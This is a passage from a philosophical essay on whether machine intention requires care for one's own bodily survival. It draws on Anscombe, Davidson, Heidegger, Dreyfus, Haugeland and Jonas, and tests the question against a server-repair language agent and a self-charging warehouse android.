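# Does Genuine Intention in Machines Require Care for One's Own Bodily Survival?

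## Intention, intentionality and care: what the claim says

The survival thesis is the claim that genuine intention requires care for one's own bodily survival. It grew out of phenomenology, the philosophical tradition that starts from how the world appears to someone living in it. Its main sources are the German philosophers Martin Heidegger and Hans Jonas and the later enactive school, which explains mind through the self-maintaining activity of living bodies. If the thesis is true, a language model intends nothing, however well it plans, because it has no life to lose, and an android, a robot with a humanlike body, would have intentions only if its body mattered to it in the right way.

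Two cases show what is in dispute. In one, an online shop's server stops responding at two in the morning, and the alarm goes to a language agent (a language model joined to memory, tools and a loop that lets it act over many steps). The agent reads the error logs, singles out an update from the previous evening, tests the older version on a spare machine, undoes the update, and checks the server every few minutes until the staff arrive. Amazon Web Services (AWS) already sells a similar product, the DevOps Agent, which it says resolves and prevents such incidents (AWS, 2026). In AWS's account, the audiobook company Audible reports a median resolution time of 8.5 minutes since adopting the product. InfoQ (2026) quotes an AWS architect who calls it an autonomous teammate, but a vendor's description of its product is poor evidence that the product intends anything.

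In the other case, an android is stacking boxes in a warehouse when its charge falls below a set level. It puts down the box, walks to the charger, and later resumes where it stopped. This case too has a real counterpart, the humanoid robot Atlas. According to Boston Dynamics (2026), Atlas goes to a charging station when its power runs low, swaps its own batteries and gets back to work.

The server agent plans more elaborately than the android but has no body to look after. The android's behaviour could come from a single rule about battery level, but it keeps the android's own body running. Most people would readily attribute intentions to both, saying that the agent is trying to get the shop back online and that the android means to recharge. Ziemke (2023), in *Understanding Social Robots*, grants that robots which steer around obstacles and approach charging stations might seem to have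 some artificial form of directedness, but holds that it differs fundamentally from the kind found in natural bodies.

### Intention and its neighbours

An intention is the state of being settled on doing something, in a way that guides further planning and action. An engineer who has settled on repairing the server tomorrow sets an alarm and turns down an early meeting. The philosopher Michael Bratman built a theory of intention on this role in planning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes three guises of intention: an intention for the future, the further intention with which someone acts, and doing something intentionally. A precondition of intention as such would have to hold for all three.

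Intentionality is the property of being about something and, despite the name, is different from intention. Beliefs, fears and intentions all have it. A child's fear of the monster under the bed is about a monster, although there is none. Intention is only one of the states that have this property, so a machine might contain states that are about a server and still intend nothing. Ziemke's remark concerns intentionality, the wider notion, so a conclusion about intention needs further argument.

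Desire is not enough for intention either, because even the strongest desire can lack the commitment to act. When the alarm rings, the engineer may get up despite wanting more than anything to stay in bed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers of action do largely agree that anyone who intends to do something also wants to do it, at least in the thin sense in which trying to get something shows that one wants it.

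Prediction is easy to confuse with intention because the same sentence can express either. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, uses the example "I am going to fail this exam." A student who is predicting failure will support the statement with evidence, such as having failed every earlier exam in the course, while a student who intends to fail will give a reason for wanting to, such as annoying his parents. Similarly, when a language agent prints "I am going to restart the server", we can't tell from the words alone whether they express an intention or only predict the program's next step.

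The last notion is goal-directed behaviour, which adjusts to reach or keep some state, whether or not anyone intends that state. A thermostat switching on and off is an example. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Leonard Dung counts bacteria and chess engines as goal-directed in a minimal sense, because ascribing goals to them helps to predict what they do. He excludes the pocket calculator, which doesn't seek out or maintain any state. The server agent and the android both easily count as goal-directed in this sense. Dung reserves "intentional agency" for acting for reasons, which is more demanding, and the dispute over machines is about whether they can act for reasons.

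### Anscombe and Davidson

Most modern work on intention starts from the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe or the American Donald Davidson. In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for the agent's reasons. The question always concerns an action under some description. In her example, a man working a pump handle is moving his arm, pumping water, filling the tank of a house and, because the water is poisoned, poisoning the people who live there. He may also be casting a funny shadow on the rock behind him. If he is asked why he is casting it and answers "I didn't know I was doing that", the question does not apply, and he is not casting the shadow intentionally.

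The descriptions of an action to which the question "Why?" applies form an order. He moves his arm because he is pumping, and he pumps because he is filling the tank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* treats this order as the core of her view. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, an encyclopedia entry on the book, points out that successive answers to "Why?" run in the opposite direction to the agent's own reasoning, which goes from end to means. The answers stop when one of them shows what is desirable about the thing wanted, because it then makes no sense to ask "What for?"

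If someone asked the server agent Anscombe's question, "Why?", it might say that it undid the update because the update was using up the memory, and that this matters because the shop cannot take orders without memory. These replies have the form of reasons for acting, but the model could have given the same replies by composing a plausible explanation afterwards, so a transcript does not show that they are the agent's reasons. The android may have no replies to give, but that need not mean that it lacks intentions, since Anscombe also discusses intention in animals, which cannot answer questions.

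In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), Davidson explained acting with an intention through what he called a primary reason, which combines a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind with a belief that this action is of that kind. The commentary *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* discusses his example of a man who turns on a light and thereby alerts a burglar. The man wanted the light on and believed that the switch would turn it on, but he had no wish to alert a burglar, so he did that unintentionally. Davidson added that the primary reason causes the action. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, he argued that a person often has many reasons for doing what he did but acted on only one of them, and that only causation picks out which one.

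Davidson later saw a gap in his early theory. Someone can intend to write a book review before opening the book, when there is not yet any action for a primary reason to explain. He came to treat intention as a state in its own right, an all-out judgement that the action is desirable. On his approach, the question about the server agent is whether it contains anything that counts as a favourable attitude and a belief, and whether these produce its behaviour in the right way.

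Neither starting point mentions a body or survival. Both require the agent to want something, and the survival thesis is a claim about what makes a want the agent's own. A borrowed purpose is one that a system merely serves for its designer or user, as a hammer serves the carpenter's. An own purpose is one the system itself has. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a similar worry in the work of the philosopher Patrick Butlin. He accepts that many language agents are agents of a kind, since they learn to choose steps that help towards a goal, but he denies that most of them have desires in a fuller sense, partly because designers specify their goals. Butlin thinks they lack a coherent set of goals acquired through learning, which a machine might develop without a body.

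### Three senses of care

"Care" can mean that things matter to a being. Rousse (2026) uses the word this way in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*. Care in this sense is morally neutral and is not a feeling of affection. A drug cartel cares about its operation just as a medical charity cares about its own. Rousse takes the concept from Heidegger, who calls it *Sorge*, but Heidegger's own concept is more specific. On his account, things matter to a being because its own existence is an issue for it. In the survival thesis, "care" has this stricter meaning.

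The biological version is a living body's concern for itself. A living thing's activity works to keep it alive, as when a bacterium swims away from a toxin. Dung, following the enactive school, describes even bacteria as pursuing goals, in a minimal sense, related to keeping the organism intact. Jonas saw this self-concern as the beginning of all purpose.

Felt concern is an experience, such as hunger, dread or desire. A popular article in Gizmodo gives the version of the thesis that many people probably have in mind, which is that a dopamine-driven feeling of motivation makes us go out into the world with intentions, and that no amount of computation will produce a feeling. The article offers little argument for this.

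Care in one of these senses can occur without care in the others, even in ordinary cases. A parent still cares about a child during a working day in which the parent has no feelings about the child. A bacterium shows self-concern, but few people would say it feels dread. An argument that establishes one kind of care therefore does not establish the others, and a writer who moves from metabolism to mattering to feeling needs to give a reason for each step.

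Whether a system is conscious is a further question. Dung assumes that a system could act for reasons without having experiences, but acknowledges that this may be false. Millière and Buckner note that even if systems built on language models have limited agency, it does not follow that they are conscious. They also describe biological naturalism, the view that consciousness depends on the fine-grained workings of living, metabolic systems. This view resembles the survival thesis, but it is about consciousness, and a person could hold either view without the other.

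### Three senses of precondition

A constitutive precondition is part of what a thing is. For example, having three sides is a constitutive precondition of being a triangle, so a figure without three sides is not a triangle, however it is drawn.

A developmental precondition is something a being needs in order to acquire a capacity. Builders need a wooden frame to put up a stone arch, but the arch stands after they take the frame away. Perhaps infants become able to intend things only through hunger and discomfort. If so, an adult who had stopped caring whether he lived could still intend things, because he had already acquired the ability.

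An evidential precondition is only our best sign that something is there. We may find it hard to credit a creature with intentions unless we see it look after itself, but how we find out about a thing is separate from what it depends on. Speaks makes this point in criticising one of Anscombe's arguments, noting that electrons do not depend on the blips on a measuring device through which physicists know of them. On this reading, if a machine never looked after itself, we would be unsure whether it had intentions, but we could not conclude that it had none.

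The survival thesis is a constitutive claim. It must be one to imply that a system that doesn't care about its bodily survival intends nothing, whatever its history or behavior.

### The argument in four steps

The case for the thesis can be put as follows.

1. To intend is to pursue an end as one's own.
2. Instrumental ends must rest on final ends that the agent itself has.
3. Only a being whose own existence is at stake for it has final ends.
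4. That stake is bodily.

Hence a system with no bodily stake intends nothing.

Step 1 excludes borrowed purposes, such as the purpose a stamp has only because someone uses it. It does not require that the agent invent its ends or be selfish about them. A clerk who stamps forms for an employer meets the requirement because he has taken up the employer's end as his own, perhaps for the sake of the wage.

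Step 2 depends on the difference between an instrumental end, which one wants as a means, and a final end, which one wants for its own sake. People do one thing in order to do another, and that in order to do a third, until they reach something they do for its own sake. The server agent undoes the update to free memory, frees memory to reopen the shop, and reopens the shop so that the owner can earn a living. If the only final end in this series is the owner's, then by step 2 the agent has no ends of its own in it. Step 2 does not require everything a person does to serve a single supreme end. Anscombe criticised the traditional proof of such an end, which goes back to Aristotle, but accepted that there must be some chains of reasons if anyone is to act intentionally.

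The argument depends mostly on step 3, which links having final ends to having an existence at stake. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026), which reads machine learning through Heidegger, gives one argument for this link, in which awareness of death creates urgency, a sense that choices matter because time is limited, and this urgency gives rise to care. Jonas reaches a similar conclusion from biology. In both versions, "at stake for it" means more than "able to perish", since a vase can break without anything being at stake for the vase.

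Under step 4, the stake must be the possible end of a living body, or of something enough like one. A firm's bankruptcy or a scholar's loss of reputation does not count.

Each of the four steps states a necessary condition, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one of them. The steps do not imply that a bodily stake is sufficient for intention. A bacterium may well have a bodily stake in what happens to it, but it does not follow that it intends anything.

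The argument clearly implies that the server agent intended nothing all night. The android is harder to classify. Its body stops without power, but it also matters whether a flat battery would be a loss to the android itself or only a nuisance for the people who run the warehouse.

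## Heidegger's concept of care and the charge that computers do not care

Whether a flat battery could be a loss to the android itself depends on what makes anything a loss to anyone. Heidegger answered that question in *Being and Time* (1927), and later versions of the survival thesis draw on his answer, often through his American readers Hubert Dreyfus and John Haugeland. His answer supports the claim that intention needs care, but gives much less support to the claim that care is about bodily survival.

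### An existence that is an issue

Heidegger uses Dasein, an ordinary German word for existence, to name the kind of being that people are. In the chapter *Care as the Being of Dasein*, he describes it as "an entity for which, in its Being, that Being is an issue". Unlike a table, which simply has its properties, a person is always working out who to be, mostly without thinking about it. Thomson (2024) explains in *Death and Demise in Being and Time* that the way someone goes about being a teacher, a father or a citizen already embodies an answer to the question of what it means for him to exist. The answer may be muddled or second-hand. For Heidegger, existence is an issue even for someone who just does whatever people generally do.

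Care is Heidegger's name for this way of existing, and it has three parts. An engineer repairing a server is ahead of herself, because she acts in light of what she could be, such as a colleague people rely on. She is already in a world, with a job, a language and customs that she did not choose. She is also alongside things, absorbed in the log file on her screen. *Haugeland's understanding* (Lemelin, 2025, *Continental Philosophy Review*) matches these parts to the future, the past and the present. Heidegger insists that they form a single structure, so nobody could have one without the others.

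Care in Heidegger's sense includes dealings with things and with other people, so it does not mean self-interest. It does not mean worry either, since someone resting shows care as much as someone engaged in politics.

Heidegger's discussion of tools connects care with purpose. A hammer is for hammering, hammering is for fastening something, and fastening it is for protection against bad weather. The protection is for the sake of sheltering Dasein, which Heidegger explains as a possibility of Dasein's own being. He holds that such a series of "in order to" always ends in a "for the sake of" that belongs to a being whose own being is an issue for it. This amounts to steps 2 and 3 of the argument, that instrumental ends rest on final ends and that only a being that cares has final ends.

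A possibility of one's being is a way of living as someone. A carpenter may hammer for the sake of being a good father or a master of his trade, and he need not have this in mind as a motive. The example is therefore not specifically about staying alive, though the mention of shelter makes it look that way.

The claim is hard to test, however. Suppose the carpenter is making a nesting box purely for the good of the birds. A Heideggerian can reply that looking after birds is one of the carpenter's ways of being someone. The same reply works for any end, so examples like the hammer show that Heidegger can redescribe human ends in this way, but not that every end requires a being whose existence is at stake.

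### Willing, drives and death

Section 41 of *Being and Time* is the most direct source for the idea that intention needs care. Heidegger writes there that willing and wishing are rooted in care "with ontological necessity". To will something is to seize on a definite thing, which he says requires three conditions. Something for the sake of which the person acts must already matter to them. A world of things to deal with must be open to them. They must also understand themselves in terms of what could become of the thing willed. A carpenter who wills to mend a roof already cares about some way of living, finds himself among roofs and ladders, and sees himself as someone who could make this roof sound.

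Unlike someone who wills, someone who merely wishes longs for possibilities without considering how they might come about, and is never satisfied with what is at hand. This contrast resembles the one between intention and desire, so it is fair to read Heidegger's "willing" as a relative of intention. However, Ha (2026), in *The Concept of Willing in Heidegger's Fundamental Ontology*, points out that the usual concept of willing is based in practical reason, while Heidegger's belongs to a level beneath explicit thought. Intention, in the sense of being settled on a plan, is usually more explicit than that.

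Heidegger's claim is constitutive, since he holds that care is present in every attitude a person takes, but it is a claim about Dasein. Even if human willing is rooted in care, it does not follow that a different kind of being, without care, wills nothing. That conclusion needs the further premise that anything worth calling willing must have the same structure as human willing, and Heidegger does not argue for this premise in section 41.

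Heidegger does not treat care as a drive to stay alive. In *Being and Time* he rejects any attempt to construct care out of drives. He describes the urge "to live" as a striving for something regardless of all else, which crowds out other possibilities. He holds that this urge depends on care, and that people can give it a different place in their lives because they care. He allows that urges may also be part of the makeup of creatures that merely live, but he thinks we can understand mere life only by starting from human existence and taking things away. Jonas later went in the opposite direction, from the organism's concern with itself up to human purposes.

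Heidegger also separates care from biological survival in his account of death. He distinguishes three things we might call dying. Perishing is the end of an organism's functions. Demise, as Thomson explains it, is a person's experience of his world collapsing for good as his body fails. Dying, in Heidegger's special sense, is a way of living in relation to one's death. In Thomson's example, pear trees perish, while people demise and die. Someone whose lungs are failing experiences being unable to breathe or sit up in bed, not what is happening in his capillaries. If his organs fail during a dreamless sleep, he perishes without any demise.

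Scholars disagree about what dying in the special sense means. Most think Heidegger is talking about mortality in something like the ordinary sense. A smaller group, including Haugeland and Blattner, thinks he means the collapse of the world in which a person's projects made sense, which the person can live through. Blattner compares it to a depressive episode. Thomson is closer to the smaller group and holds that death in this sense requires neither perishing nor demise, but he complains that the group leaves it baffling why Heidegger chose the word "death". He explains the choice by arguing that demise leads towards the experience of one's world having ended, but that one can have this experience only through a collapse that one survives. Hoffman, from the larger group, objected to Thomson that death cannot be something one lives through. *Temporal finitude and finitude of possibility*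 (2007) argues that Heidegger means both the limit on a person's time and the limit on what a person is able to be.

In the chapter *Dasein's Possibility of Being-a-Whole, and Being-Towards-Death*, Heidegger clearly warns against confusing anxiety in the face of death with fear of one's demise. For him, anxiety concerns a person's whole existence in a world, whereas fear concerns a particular threat within it.

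This is a problem for step 4, which says that a scholar's loss of reputation does not count as a stake. If care is about who one is, excluding that loss looks like a mistake. Haugeland asks who a scientist is, professionally, once the specialty has died, and he takes losses of this kind to be what Heidegger meant by death. On the more common reading, mortality is still relevant, because limited time forces people to choose between possible lives. Even then, death matters because of the life it cuts short, and bodily survival matters for the sake of that life. Heidegger therefore offers some support for step 3, but step 4 needs a different argument.

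### The body as "I can"

The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty gave the body a place it lacks in Heidegger's definition of care. His best-known case, from *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945), is Schneider, a soldier whose brain was injured in the First World War. In the passage that *Merleau-Ponty on the Body* discusses, the patient cannot point to a part of his body on request, yet his hand goes straight to the spot where a mosquito is stinging him. He seems to know where the spot is when he scratches it but not when he is asked to point to it.

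Merleau-Ponty concluded that the body has its own way of being directed at things, which does not depend on a thought about where they are. He called this motor intentionality. *Motor Intentionality*, a set of notes on the book, distinguishes it from both mental representations and conditioned reflexes, and connects it with his slogan that consciousness is originally an "I can" rather than an "I think that".

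Jensen (2009), in *Motor Intentionality and the Case of Schneider*, objects that Merleau-Ponty uses Schneider in two incompatible ways. Merleau-Ponty treats the scratching as evidence of intact motor intentionality, and the failure to point as evidence of what happens when it is damaged. If the injury did damage it, the scratching may be abnormal too, and is poor evidence of how healthy people reach for things. The case still suggests the more modest conclusion that someone can reach for a place without being able to point to it.

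Even if Merleau-Ponty was right, motor intentionality would add a body to step 4 but not a concern for survival. Schneider's practised body and the sting explain his movement, whether or not he cares if he lives. Motor intentionality is also a form of intentionality, which is different from intention, and a person can scratch an itch without having settled on doing so. An argument from motor intentionality to intention would have to show that plans and commitments depend on bodily skill.

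### Dreyfus and the frame problem

Dreyfus (2007) made a similar claim about intelligence in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed and How Fixing it Would Require Making it More Heideggerian*. He argued that the hard problem for AI had always been knowing which facts are relevant in a given situation, not storing enough of them. One version of this is the frame problem. When something in the world changes, a program that stores a description of the world must determine which of its facts still hold. If a teacher opens a classroom window, the room gets cooler but the writing on the blackboard stays as it was. People don't have to work this out, but the program needs some way to do so without checking every fact it has.

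Marvin Minsky, who headed the AI laboratory at MIT, suggested giving programs descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, each listing the facts that normally matter in that situation. Dreyfus replied that a program would first have to recognise which situation it was in, and that for this it would need another description, and so on without end.

Dreyfus thought that researchers closer to Heidegger had avoided the problem. Rodney Brooks built robots that relied on their sensors instead of an internal model of the world, but they responded only to a fixed set of features. Phil Agre and David Chapman's program Pengi played a computer game in which a player and penguins kick blocks of ice at each other. Dreyfus admired the way it treated things according to their role in the action, but it followed set rules and did not learn.

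Dreyfus's own solution relied on the body. He argued that a living thing's needs and abilities already organise the world it meets, so it does not start from neutral facts and then assign importance to them. He found a model of this in the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's work on rabbits. When a hungry rabbit sniffs around and finds food, connections in its brain grow stronger depending on how well the food satisfied its need. Later, the smell of a carrot sets off a pattern of activity across the whole olfactory bulb. Freeman held that this pattern reflects what carrots have come to mean to the rabbit and readies it to eat without any inference.

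Dreyfus did not object to using computers as such, since Freeman had programmed his model. But he worried that a program would find things significant in the way we do only if it included a model of a body very much like ours, with our needs, pleasures, pains and cultural background. Without such a model, he thought, it could not learn to act intelligently in our world, and he saw no chance of building one in such detail.

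These claims have not held up as predictions about performance. In an earlier text, *The Role of the Body in Intelligent Behavior*, Dreyfus observed that computers excelled at logic and formal languages but struggled with pattern recognition and ordinary language, and he suggested that the detached forms of intelligence might depend on the involved, bodily ones. Language models have since mastered ordinary language without a body. Lemelin notes that even researchers who had long raised the problem of common sense, such as Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, concede that language models have beaten the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to.

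Dreyfus illustrated open-ended relevance with a bet on a horse race. The horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just quarrelled with the owner, and a human expert who learns such a fact can see that it might decide the race. Current language models can also identify such facts as relevant. The server agent does something similar when it picks out one update as the likely cause of a failure.

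A defender of Dreyfus might say that language models learn what is relevant from human writing, which already separates what matters from what doesn't. That is plausible, but anyone who says it concedes that a machine can learn to judge relevance without having a person's needs. Dreyfus's criticism of the older programs was stronger, since success came from networks that learn from examples rather than from hand-written lists of facts and rules.

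Dreyfus's claim about mattering also holds. A language model can identify the allergy as important to somebody who has bet on the horse, but this does not show that the result of the race matters to the model. As he makes it here, though, the claim is closer to biology than to *Being and Time*. He explains in a note that he is dealing only with the kind of significance that people share with animals, and leaving aside the meaning that things have for beings who take a stand on their own existence. A carrot has the first kind of significance for a rabbit, which does not take such a stand.

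### "Computers don't give a damn"

Haugeland was concerned with this human kind of meaning. In his essay "Understanding Natural Language" (1979), he wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that "computers don't give a damn". He reached this conclusion by asking how much a reader must bring to a text.

Understanding depends partly on knowledge of rules, as when we interpret a chess move in light of the game so far. It also depends on common sense. To understand "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet", one has to know what people do with dripping coats. Detective stories also require a sense of the whole situation, because the meaning of a clue depends on where the plot may be going.

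Haugeland also argued that a reader needs a self that events can enlarge or diminish. Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes, explains the point through guilt, shame and embarrassment. Haugeland described an embarrassing episode and argued that nobody could translate an account of it into German without grasping that it was embarrassing. He concluded that only a being that cares about who it is can read. He held that machines "at present" have no personality and that nothing can therefore really matter to them, which leaves open what a later machine might be like.

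Lemelin applies the argument to language models. He accepts that they can now handle rules, common sense and situations. When asked about the raincoat, ChatGPT correctly identified the coat as the wet thing and explained why the other reading would be confusing. But he denies that language models understand anything, because they do not care.

Lemelin argues that care changes abilities themselves, rather than being an extra part added to abilities that people and machines share. This is his answer to the natural objection that doing the same job is enough, just as an aeroplane really flies although it does not flap its wings. His example is a biologist studying cell division, for whom getting it right matters to her standing among colleagues, her self-respect and her hopes for her life. To take full responsibility, she would have to be ready to give up the whole framework of her field if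 it stopped working. On this view, what a language model does with a text differs in kind from her reading, even where the results are the same.

The weak point of Lemelin's argument is that he largely assumes language models do not care. If their output can match that of a reader who cares, it cannot settle whether they care. He cites a lawsuit in which a mother alleges that a chatbot led her son to kill himself, but people who care can also do terrible harm, so harm alone does not show indifference.

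His topic is also understanding, so his argument applies to intention only if a system cannot intend what it does not understand. That premise is reasonable for an agent that works through language. If the server agent does not understand what it means for a shop to be open, it is hard to see how it could be settled on reopening one.

Like Haugeland, Lemelin takes the death that matters for care to be the breakdown of the norms and ways of living through which someone makes sense of the world. He explicitly distinguishes this from biological self-preservation, and he does not claim that language models fail to care because they have no bodies to lose.

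### Care without flesh

If this is what care is, it is not obvious why care should require a biological body. A machine with a lasting identity, commitments it could betray and a way of life that could break down might seem to meet the description, whatever it is made of. An essay in Epoché Magazine (2023) uses Heidegger and Haugeland to argue for something like this. It proposes making AI models better at heeding finitude, time and a complex world, and concludes that, given long enough, we might make computers give a damn. *AGI as Second Being* (2025) likewise proposes that an AI could become a "Second Being" by meeting existential conditions it calls generativity, coordination and sustaining.

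One Heideggerian answer, drawn from Lemelin's distinction, is that nobody can make a system care by adding components such as a time limit or a model of itself. This is a good objection to building a caring machine that way, but it does not rule out a machine whose abilities involved care from the start, or one that came to care through a change in the whole system.

A Heideggerian could also appeal to another part of care, being already in a world. People have to live with a past they did not choose. The server agent's operators, however, can wipe its memory and give it a new task tomorrow, and it is hard to say what the agent itself would have lost. That is a serious reason to doubt that the agent cares. But the agent lacks a history of its own, and a machine might have such a history without a living body.

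Dreyfus's answer brings back the body, because he holds that things can be significant for a being in the way they are for us only if it has needs and pains like ours. But he also counts a rabbit's world as significant, even though a rabbit's needs differ a good deal from ours. His argument therefore gives us reason to expect that a machine without flesh would care about different things, but it leaves open whether such a machine could care at all. To show that it couldn't, one would have to argue that existence can be an issue only for something alive. Heidegger offers no such argument, and on Thomson's reading he denies that being alive defines Dasein.

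## Jonas's argument that having a purpose depends on a life's concern with itself

Hans Jonas, a former student of Heidegger, tried to supply the argument that Heidegger's account lacks. He wanted to show that only a living thing can have a purpose, and he began by attacking a theory that implies a torpedo can have one. Jonas published the attack in a 1953 essay on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals, and reprinted the essay in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). If the attack succeeds, it supports steps 3 and 4 of the argument together, because the existence Jonas has in mind is an organism's from the start.

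### A torpedo with a purpose

Jonas criticized *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, a short paper by the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow (1943). They wanted to make purpose a respectable scientific concept again. They thought teleology, the study of purposes, had fallen into disrepute because people took it to mean that a later event could cause an earlier one. They avoided this implication by looking only at how an object and its surroundings affect each other, leaving aside what the object is made of and how it works inside.

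Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". By a goal they meant a final condition in which the object stands in some definite relation to another object or event, as when a torpedo meets a ship. They thought only some machines are purposeful. A clock is designed for a purpose and runs in an orderly way, but it does not move towards any final condition. People may use a gun for a purpose, but they can also fire it at random, so reaching a goal is not part of how it works. But they called a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism intrinsically purposeful.

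Negative feedback sets the torpedo apart. The torpedo receives signals from the target, and the difference between its present state and the goal controls what it does next. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour of this kind. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but not teleological, because it is too fast for the snake to correct by sight.

Rosenblueth and colleagues supported the theory by comparing a machine with a patient. A machine that chases a moving light may overshoot, turn back too sharply and overshoot again, in wider and wider swings, until it misses the light. When a patient with a diseased cerebellum lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings in the same way and the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum controls the feedback involved in purposeful movement. The likeness is reasonable evidence that people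 rely on feedback to carry out their purposes, but much weaker evidence that having a purpose consists in feedback, since the patient still wants to drink when his feedback fails.

By the 1943 definition, the server agent and the android both have purposes, but so does a thermostat. The agent keeps comparing the state of the server with the state it is meant to restore, and the android's charge level controls when it goes to the charger. The definition identifies goal-directed behaviour, and the question is whether a machine needs anything more for a purpose to be its own. Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that no qualitative difference between machines and organisms had appeared "so far", but Jonas thought there was one.

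Sachs (2022) explains in *Naturalized Teleology* that Jonas objected to cybernetics as a philosophy but had no objection to the engineering. Its advocates applied a single set of concepts to missiles, animals and abstract thought. Jonas recognised that such a theory, if successful, would overcome the split between matter and mind for the first time since Aristotelianism.

### Whose purpose it is

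Jonas begins with a torpedo that a human pilot steers, then replaces the pilot with a regulator that connects a target detector to the rudder control. He first looks for the purpose in the parts of this second torpedo. The regulator is the most likely candidate, but it only converts one physical state into another, and nothing about it makes sinking a ship its aim. In Sachs's account, Jonas adds that the regulator can't resist its own decay any better than the rest of the torpedo can.

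Jonas also thinks that assembling the torpedo does not make the purpose belong to the torpedo as a whole. This step needs more support, because wholes often have properties that their parts lack. A car can carry a family to the coast, for example, though none of its parts can do so alone. Jonas argues that the whole torpedo is still an instrument for carrying out somebody's purpose, and that assembling an instrument does not create anyone for whom the result matters.

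A torpedo with a pilot may follow exactly the same course as one without, but the pilot has a purpose. If he leaves the torpedo, he may still want to sink the ship and look for another way to do it. The torpedo loses no purpose when he leaves, because it never had one of its own. So two systems can show the same feedback behaviour although only one of them contains a being with a purpose.

The example is effective against the 1943 definition, which is based only on outward behaviour. It is less effective as a test for machines in general. An engineer can also move the regulator from one torpedo to another, and it will steer the second just as well. Jonas could answer that a regulator on a shelf has no purpose, whereas the pilot keeps his when he has nothing to steer. But a language agent that keeps its task in memory and tries a second tool when the first one breaks also carries a goal from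 one means to another. If the agent's goal is still not its own, the reason can't be that the goal is tied to a single mechanism.

Jonas's main distinction is between serving a purpose and having one, which corresponds to the difference between borrowed and own purposes. The word "intrinsic" in the 1943 paper blurs this distinction. A gunner aims a gun, whereas the target-seeking torpedo corrects its own course. The torpedo therefore contains the means of reaching the goal in a way that the gun does not, but it does not follow that the goal is the torpedo's own.

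A commander can treat the pilot as a tool too, interchangeable with the regulator as a way of getting a torpedo to its target. The pilot serves the commander's purpose, yet he also has purposes of his own, including whatever led him to obey. So the fact that people designed a machine and set it to work doesn't show that it has no ends of its own, though arguments about AI often treat it as if it did. People also train pilots and give them orders. Jonas therefore has to explain what having a purpose requires before he can deny that the torpedo has one.

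Jonas answers by asking why the regulator and the pilot turn the rudder. The regulator's action is soon traced back to the people who built and launched the torpedo. The pilot turns the rudder for aims of his own, which Jonas holds are ultimately grounded in the concern that every living thing has with itself. Feedback can explain how an animal keeps on course for food, but not why food is a goal for it. According to Sachs, the core of Jonas's criticism is that cybernetics has no concept of need, concern or interest.

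### Existence as a task

Jonas bases this concern on metabolism, the constant exchange of material by which an organism keeps itself alive. He had worked out the idea in letters to his wife almost a decade before the essay on cybernetics. In *Didactic Letters to Lore Jonas, 1944*, he contrasts a particle of matter with a living being. A particle remains the same particle without having to do anything, because it follows an unbroken path through space and time. An organism remains the same organism only by taking in new material and expelling old material. Its identity is "its own incessant production", and it would cease to exist if it ever merely stayed as it was.

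In *The Phenomenon of Life*, Jonas calls this condition "needful freedom". An organism is free with respect to its matter, since it doesn't depend on any particular collection of atoms. But it must use this freedom continually, so it needs new matter, and therefore a world to get it from. *The Dialectical Dynamic of Life's Self-Preservation in Hans Jonas' Philosophical Biology* (Franzini Tibaldeo and Frogneux, 2020) quotes a related essay in which Jonas defines individuals as entities "whose being is their own doing", so that their existence is a task they could fail at any moment.

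The definition echoes Heidegger's claim that a person's existence is an issue for that person. Jonas extends the idea to every organism, including those that take no stand on who they are. For a bacterium, the issue is whether it continues to exist.

From this starting point, Jonas describes how purpose grows through the animal kingdom. A plant usually takes in what it needs where it stands, but an animal has to cross a distance to its food, which takes time. Di Paolo's review of the book, *"The Phenomenon of Life", by Hans Jonas*, explains how this gap makes room for perception, movement and emotion. Need becomes appetite for something the animal does not yet have, and danger becomes something to fear. People can also form images of what is absent, and eventually an image of themselves by which they can shape their lives.

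A torpedo in storage does nothing and is still a torpedo, whereas an organism that stopped all its activity would usually be dead. As Di Paolo puts Jonas's view, the purposes of a goal-seeking machine come from elsewhere and do not feed back into what the machine is made of. The warehouse android similarly needs power to walk, but not to remain an android. The staff can plug it in a month later and find it unharmed, so on Jonas's account a flat battery is not a loss to the android.

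Metabolism does not replace quite all of an organism's matter, though some of Jonas's phrases suggest that it does. Dheur and Saupe point to a brief appendix in which he treats DNA and the nerve cells of higher animals as exceptions that stay materially the same. These exceptions do little harm to his main point, because an organism could keep some of its material for life and still depend on its own activity to survive. They do show that the replacement of matter is less important to his argument than the risk of failure, which is what a defender of the survival thesis needs.

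### Where the whys end

Even if every organism is concerned with itself, it does not follow that every purpose rests on this concern. Suppose someone asks the pilot why he is steering towards the ship. He answers that he wants to sink it before it reaches the coast, because it is carrying troops who would land in the town where his children live. Anscombe's question "What for?" has no further use here, because he wants his children's safety for its own sake. He has not mentioned his own survival.

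Jonas could go on to ask why the pilot cares about his children, and answer that he is a living being and that all life is concerned with itself. The earlier answers were the pilot's reasons for acting, but this one is an explanation, perhaps a correct one, of how creatures that love their children came to exist. The pilot does not protect his children in order to express life's concern with itself, any more than he does so in order to spread his genes. The series of reasons supports step 2, that there must be some final end, but it doesn't show that this end has to be the agent's own continued existence. That reading is even harder to defend when the pilot accepts his own death.

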